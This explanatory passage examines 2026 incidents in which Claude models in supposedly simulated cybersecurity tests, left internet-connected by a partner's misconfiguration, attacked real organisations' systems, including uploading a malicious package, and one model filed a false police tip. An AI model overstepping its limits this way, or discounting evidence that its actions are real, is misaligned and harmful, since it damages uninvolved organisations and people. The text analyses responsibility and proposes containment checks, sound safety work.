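Bringing in outsiders also creates a handover, and either side can assume the other has checked something. This went badly wrong in a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026.

In these tests, Claude models had to attack computer systems that were supposed to be simulated. An outside partner built the environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says the models had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four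 cases.

The partner was responsible for building what it had promised, including a closed network. But Anthropic chose to run a model capable of real attacks in someone else's environment, and the organisations its models attacked had not agreed to any of this. Anthropic therefore had the stronger duty to check that the network was closed, regardless of the contract. The models' conduct deserves separate criticism. Telling a model that everything is simulated is a poor safeguard, because if the network is not actually closed, the instruction removes the model's reason to hold back from attacking real systems.

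A simple check is to have a program inside the environment try to reach several outside addresses before each run, and to start the test only if every attempt fails. The developer can also block outgoing connections on equipment it controls, so that a mistake by the partner isn't enough to give the model outside access. During the test, someone should be responsible for watching network traffic and have the authority to stop everything. Because two organisations are involved, the contract should name that person.

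Separation is not to blame for all of this. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. One model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, and nobody detected and reported it for two months. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. This makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic, since many agents need the web to do their work, but it prevents a model under evaluation from attacking a stranger's computer over the internet.
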